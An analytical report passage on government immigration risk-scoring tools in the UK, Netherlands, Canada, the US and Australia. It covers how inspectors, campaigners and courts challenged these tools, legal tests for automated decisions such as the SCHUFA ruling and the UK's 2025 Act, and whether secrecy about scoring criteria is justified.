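Agencies have rarely tested their scores in public, so inspectors, campaigners, journalists and the people being scored have done much of the checking. Their scrutiny twice stopped an agency from using or building a system. The Home Office withdrew its Streaming Tool in 2020 after campaigners went to court, and ICE dropped automated prediction from its extreme vetting plan in 2018 after public criticism. Most other checks produced information but didn't stop the system from being used, and very few people got a wrong rating or decision corrected.

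The table lists the main checks. The last two rows don't involve risk scores and are included for comparison. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (ICO, 2026) covers errors in a British border watchlist, and *Federal Court Vacates State Department's 75-Country Immigrant Visa Suspension* (Mehta and Chowdhary, 2026) describes a US halt on immigrant visas.

| System and check | Started by | What came out | Time taken | What changed | Remedy for individuals |
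|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Streaming Tool: inspections | Chief inspector | Refusal rates and daily targets by colour | Reports in 2017 and 2020 | Home Office rejected the main warning | None known |
| UK Streaming Tool: court claim | JCWI and Foxglove | That nationality counted, but not which ones | About 2 months from filing | Home Office withdrew the tool, then resumed using nationality in 2021 | None known |
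| UK marriage triage: information request | Public Law Project | Some of the criteria | Over 2 years | Nothing known | None |
| UK IPIC: information request and complaint | A requester; Privacy International | A general account of the rules | Request failed in 2024; no outcome announced for the 2025 complaint | Nothing known | None |
| Dutch IOB: internal advice | Ministry's data protection officer | Nothing until a leak in 2023 | Advice to stop in 2022 | Ministry sought other opinions and kept nationality | None |
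| Dutch IOB: regulator's inquiry | Privacy regulator | No public finding | Over 3 years so far | Nothing known | None |
| Dutch IOB: court appeals | Refused applicants | Use of IOB; profiles for the judges only | One ruling in July 2026; another case running since 2023 | Court faulted the ministry for not mentioning IOB | One appeal upheld, but the refusal stood |
| Canada's visa triage: peer review and impact assessment | Immigration department | Outline of the method | Before the 2018 launch and the 2022 expansion | No known change to the target | None |
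| US detention tool: records lawsuit | Evans and Koulish | Scoring rules for 2012 to 2015 | Over 6 years | Nothing known | None |
| US detention tool: New York lawsuit | NYCLU | Data on 20,433 decisions, from an earlier lawsuit | Under a year from filing | One office had to decide cases individually | Individual decisions, in New York only |
| US detention tool: audit | Inspector General | Skipped assessments and unexplained releases | Report in 2024 | ICE agreed to write a policy | None |
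| US extreme vetting: open letters | 56 civil society groups and 54 experts | Objections to plans already known | 6 months | ICE dropped automated prediction | Not needed; nobody had a score yet |
| Australian security ratings: inspections | Ombudsman | Victims recorded as offenders | Several reports | Tool unchanged by 2023 | None known |
| Australian security ratings: complaint | Mr VA | His own file | About 20 months | Serco lowered his rating but kept the tool | Correction, after an assault |
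| Australian detention contractor: privacy ruling | A person known as AEZ | Breaches of the duty to keep accurate records | Ruling in 2023 | Regulator ordered an apology | A$1,500 |
| UK border watchlist: reprimand | ICO | No proper way to correct errors | About 2 years from launch | Home Office set up a temporary reporting system | About 5,000 incorrect records removed |
| US visa halt: lawsuit | Legal organisations, families and applicants | The rule was public from the start | 200 days from filing | Court struck down the policy | Fresh decisions ordered, but partly on hold |

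Both successful challenges to a whole system came when the agency had to act. The Home Office faced a court hearing, and ICE had not yet signed a contract. The Dutch privacy officer, the British inspectors and Canada's peer reviewers could only advise, which left the decision to the agency. Canada published its impact assessment three days before announcing the worldwide expansion, too late for outside comment to affect that decision. The EU's Guidance Board for ETIAS is also advisory, but it started work before launch.

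Advisory checks can still matter later. The campaigners built their case against the Streaming Tool largely on refusal rates Bolt had collected, and NYCLU used the records from its first lawsuit to bring its second. The table may also give too favourable a picture, because it cannot include scores that nobody outside the agency has discovered.

### Disclosure, withdrawal and correction

Outsiders may learn how a system works without stopping its use. Researchers put ICE's scoring rules online, for example, and ICE kept using the tool. Even when an agency does stop using a system, the people already affected may get no help.

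In January and February 2017, the Croydon office alone refused about 3,300 visit applications that the Streaming Tool had rated red. The Home Office later withdrew the tool but does not appear to have reopened any of these refusals. It could have found the files, since it gave Bolt the figures by colour, and it could have asked officers to re-examine a sample without seeing the rating. Many of the applicants were probably ineligible, but nobody knows how many were eligible, and an old refusal can make the next application harder.

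Mr VA got a correction without a withdrawal. Serco lowered his rating and went on using the same tool for everyone else.

The British watchlist shows that an agency can correct records in large numbers once staff have a way to report mistakes. Before the Home Office moved to a new border system called Helios in October 2024, a dedicated team fixed errors in real time. In Helios, only the owner of the original data could change a record, and staff had no dedicated channel for reporting mistakes to the owner. Managers had also told staff to leave personal information out of error reports, which made it almost impossible to work out whose record needed fixing. During the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them.

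The Home Office set up a temporary reporting system in October 2025. By March 2026 staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. The reprimand, a formal criticism, came eight months after that, so it did not cause the repair, though the investigation may have encouraged it.

### Why people rarely contest a score

Most people never learn that they have a score. The two Dutch applicants who challenged IOB found out about it only during their court cases, so people who don't challenge a refusal in court probably never hear of it. In Britain, the MP Pete Wishart criticises the Home Office for not telling asylum applicants when it uses AI in their cases, according to Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026). American immigration judges review detention without seeing the risk levels that ICE used.

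People who find out that software was involved in their case are usually told that an officer made the decision. Canada's Federal Court accepted that answer when a man argued that software had produced his refusal. The officer's name shows who is legally responsible for a decision, but not what caused it. ICE supervisors formally made every detention decision, yet Hausman found that a single software update roughly halved releases.

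Agencies also treat triage as a step that comes before any decision. The Dutch ministry defends its tracks this way, and the British tribunal accepted the same argument about marriage triage. This leaves some people with nothing to appeal, such as an applicant whose visa is granted but arrives after the wedding it was needed for.

These barriers multiply. Suppose a system wrongly sends 1,000 people to a slow track. If one in 50 learns of the score, a quarter of those find a lawyer, and two in five of those win, the agency loses two cases. These figures are invented, but they show why an agency should not treat few successful challenges as evidence that its scores are accurate.

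### When a score is itself a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, passed on negative information about a woman identified as OQ, who was then refused a loan. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase the parts she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

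Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The court held that calculating a probability can be a decision, since the term is broad, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. SCHUFA was therefore making a decision when it produced the score.

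The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. After the ruling, a company or agency that produces such a score needs a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent to justify it, along with safeguards. The person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

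This ruling helps visa applicants less than it might seem, because it depends on a finding of fact about how banks behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Dutch officers refused 33% of applications on the intensive track, and British officers refused 51% of red ones at Croydon. Neither figure is close to "almost all". Red applicants were still 14 times as likely as green ones to be refused, but some of that gap may reflect weaker applications. To prove that officers relied heavily on the rating, an applicant would need evidence that only the agency can produce. ICE's tool fits the ruling much better, because officers almost never overrode its detention recommendations, but the regulation does not govern American immigration detention.

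Applicants for Dutch visas may have a better argument if they treat the track assignment as the decision. Software assigns the track without an officer, and the court's definition of a decision can include a measure that significantly affects someone. An applicant would have to show that the extra checks or the delay had a serious effect. A few more days of waiting probably would not qualify, but a delay that made someone miss a parent's funeral might. The gap that worried the court is smaller here because the same ministry produces the score and decides the visa, which also gives the ministry less excuse for failing to explain the score.

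British courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because the EU court issued it after Britain left the EU.

### Meaningful human involvement in British law

Britain has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new rules, in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, apply to decisions made since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has a significant effect on someone, the agency must inform them, let them make representations and contest the result, and give them access to a human reviewer. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

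The word "meaningful" improves the test, because an official who merely clicks to accept a recommendation may not satisfy it. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision was based on profiling. A migrant could use the test to challenge IPIC if officials accepted nearly every recommendation within seconds.

But the safeguards are all or nothing. The Home Office could reasonably call the Croydon officers' involvement meaningful under the new test, because they did not simply copy the red ratings. The applicants would then get none of these safeguards, however much the colour had influenced the officers. The test also does not cover whether a score has the right target.

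With Parliament's approval, ministers can change the test by issuing regulations that define what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. The regulations could require that reviewers have enough time and can see the underlying records, or they could weaken the test by accepting a click as review. An agency processing data for law enforcement can also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The ICO opened a consultation on guidance for the new rules in March 2026.

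Another British measure, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, requires central government departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. Each record covers matters such as the tool's purpose, its data and the role of human reviewers. This could save a charity years of requests to establish that a tool exists. However, departments can leave out sensitive information, and applicants cannot learn from a record whether the tool scored them. Open Rights Group says that officials already routinely cite national security to refuse or redact information about AI in immigration.

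### How American agencies classify their tools

US federal rules also depend on how much officials rely on the software. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) examines the April 2025 memorandum in which the White House budget office set out these rules. An AI system is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An agency must assess the effects of such a system, train its staff, offer people an appeal and accept public feedback. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these duties.

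The memorandum presumes that several DHS tools are high-impact, but DHS has said they are not, because officials do not rely fully on the output. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole and argues that people cannot review an output without being influenced by it. One of her examples is a network of surveillance towers that detect people and alert border agents. Agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

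The argument is convincing about where agents go, but a risk score is harder to check than an alert. An agent who responds to an alert can see whether anyone is there, while a supervisor reviewing a "high flight risk" rating cannot observe whether the person will flee and may have little other information. Human review is therefore weakest for predictions about the future, which include most immigration risk scores.

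DHS classifies the Hurricane Score as high-impact, so Froude's claim that the department has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools that way is too broad. But people with a Hurricane Score still have no appeal, and a hand-written points system such as ICE's detention tool might not count as AI. Changing a tool's classification may therefore achieve little unless the duty to offer an appeal becomes harder to avoid.

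### The halt on visas for 75 countries

On 14 January 2026 the State Department announced that it would stop issuing immigrant visas, which allow people to settle in the United States, to citizens of 75 countries. It said these immigrants were likely to need public assistance. Consular officers still had to interview applicants and assess each one's finances, but then had to refuse even those who qualified. They also had to cancel visas that consulates had printed but not handed over, according to NPR's *Trump administration's 75-country visa ban was illegal, judge rules*.

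Opponents sued 19 days after this policy was announced, without having to discover it or prove that it used nationality. Judge Jeannette Vargas struck it down on 21 August, writing that "in many ways, this is not a challenging case." She found that the policy violated American law, which prohibits discrimination by nationality in issuing immigrant visas, and that the Secretary of State had taken over decisions that Congress had given to consular officers.

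American courts generally do not review an individual officer's visa decision. Vargas could hear this case because the plaintiffs challenged a department-wide policy. Mehta and Chowdhary explain that the government also could not rely on the officers' formal role, because the policy allowed them only one outcome for these applicants.

Suppose the department had instead added points for the same 75 nationalities to a secret score of each applicant's risk of needing benefits. Officers would have refused most of these applicants but approved a few, and each refusal would have cited the applicant's own finances. The nationality discrimination might have been almost as severe but much harder to prove, because applicants would have had trouble learning that the score existed, showing that it affected their case, or getting a court to look beyond the individual decision.

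Litigation also revealed the reasoning behind the open rule. *Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Bless, New and colleagues, 2026) describes the 52 pages of records that the government produced in a parallel case. According to the motion, the only analysis was a single page that used an unexplained "welfare" metric with a 30% threshold, and the department exempted some countries above the threshold for foreign policy reasons. If the plaintiffs' account is accurate, this policy also had the wrong target. The legal question is whether a particular applicant is likely to depend on public benefits, which a national figure cannot determine. The plaintiffs made this argument in May, four months after the announcement.

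An openly stated rule can still survive a challenge. Vargas rejected the claims that the policy broke the law on public benefits and that the department should have consulted the public first. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld an openly stated travel ban because it restricted entry, which the law against discrimination in issuing visas does not cover. A separate ban on 39 countries remains in force. The result in Vargas's case, however, fits with another 2026 ruling. In June a federal court ended policies that let US immigration officials count nationality against some applicants already seeking benefits such as work permits, according to Stony Brook University's *Court Orders Changes to USCIS Application Processing* (2026).

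Correcting past refusals has been much slower than withdrawing the policy. Vargas set aside refusals that rested solely on the policy and sent those applications back for new decisions. The State Department estimates that about 43,000 applications are marked as refused under the halt (EconoTimes, *U.S. Appeals Court Keeps 75-Country Visa Pause Vacated*, 2026). In the first six weeks, officials decided about 706 of them, approving 318 and refusing 388. At that pace the rest would take almost seven years, though consulates may have sped up since.

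On 19 October an appeals court left the policy struck down but temporarily suspended the part of the order that dealt with past refusals. Martínez-Beltrán (2026) reports in *Court ruling fails to end wait for thousands of immigrants stuck abroad* that applicants were still waiting a week later. The department can at least find the affected files, because officers had to mark them. If agencies recorded the score and its version in every file, they could also find the affected files after withdrawing a scoring tool.

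### What secrecy has protected

Agencies mostly say they need secrecy to prevent manipulation, and some also cite planned operations or national security. The concern about manipulation is reasonable, and both the British tribunal and the Dutch court accepted it.

There is little evidence that past disclosures caused harm. None of the agencies in these cases appears to have published an example of someone exploiting a disclosed rule. ICE's points and thresholds are online, and the problems the Inspector General found in 2024 were skipped assessments and poor explanations by officials. Journalists revealed Dutch visa profiles in 2023, and the ministry kept using the system. The Home Office has not reported a rise in staged trips since disclosing that its marriage tool counts a couple's travel together.

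This is only modestly reassuring. ICE had already changed its scoring by the time researchers published the old rules, so knowing them was of limited use. Successful deception may also go unnoticed, and an agency that notices it may not want to disclose how it was done.

An agency could measure the harm from disclosing its criteria instead of assuming it. Suppose 60% of couples reported shared trips before the Home Office disclosed that criterion, and 80% did afterwards. Officials could check a random sample of those claims from each period. If many more of the later claims were false, disclosure would have done harm. If most were true, couples would be providing better evidence, although some might have travelled only to pass.

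Secrecy also caused a long delay in correcting Mr VA's file and left Canadian applicants guessing. Open Rights Group says that authorities have pressured at least one researcher to withdraw published findings, which would make it harder to check whether these systems work.

Agencies can protect sensitive rules without hiding everything. They could show people the facts recorded about them and publish old rules after a fixed delay. They could also let judges see current rules in confidence, as the Dutch ministry has done. But a lawyer who has not seen those rules cannot argue that officials built them to predict the wrong outcome.
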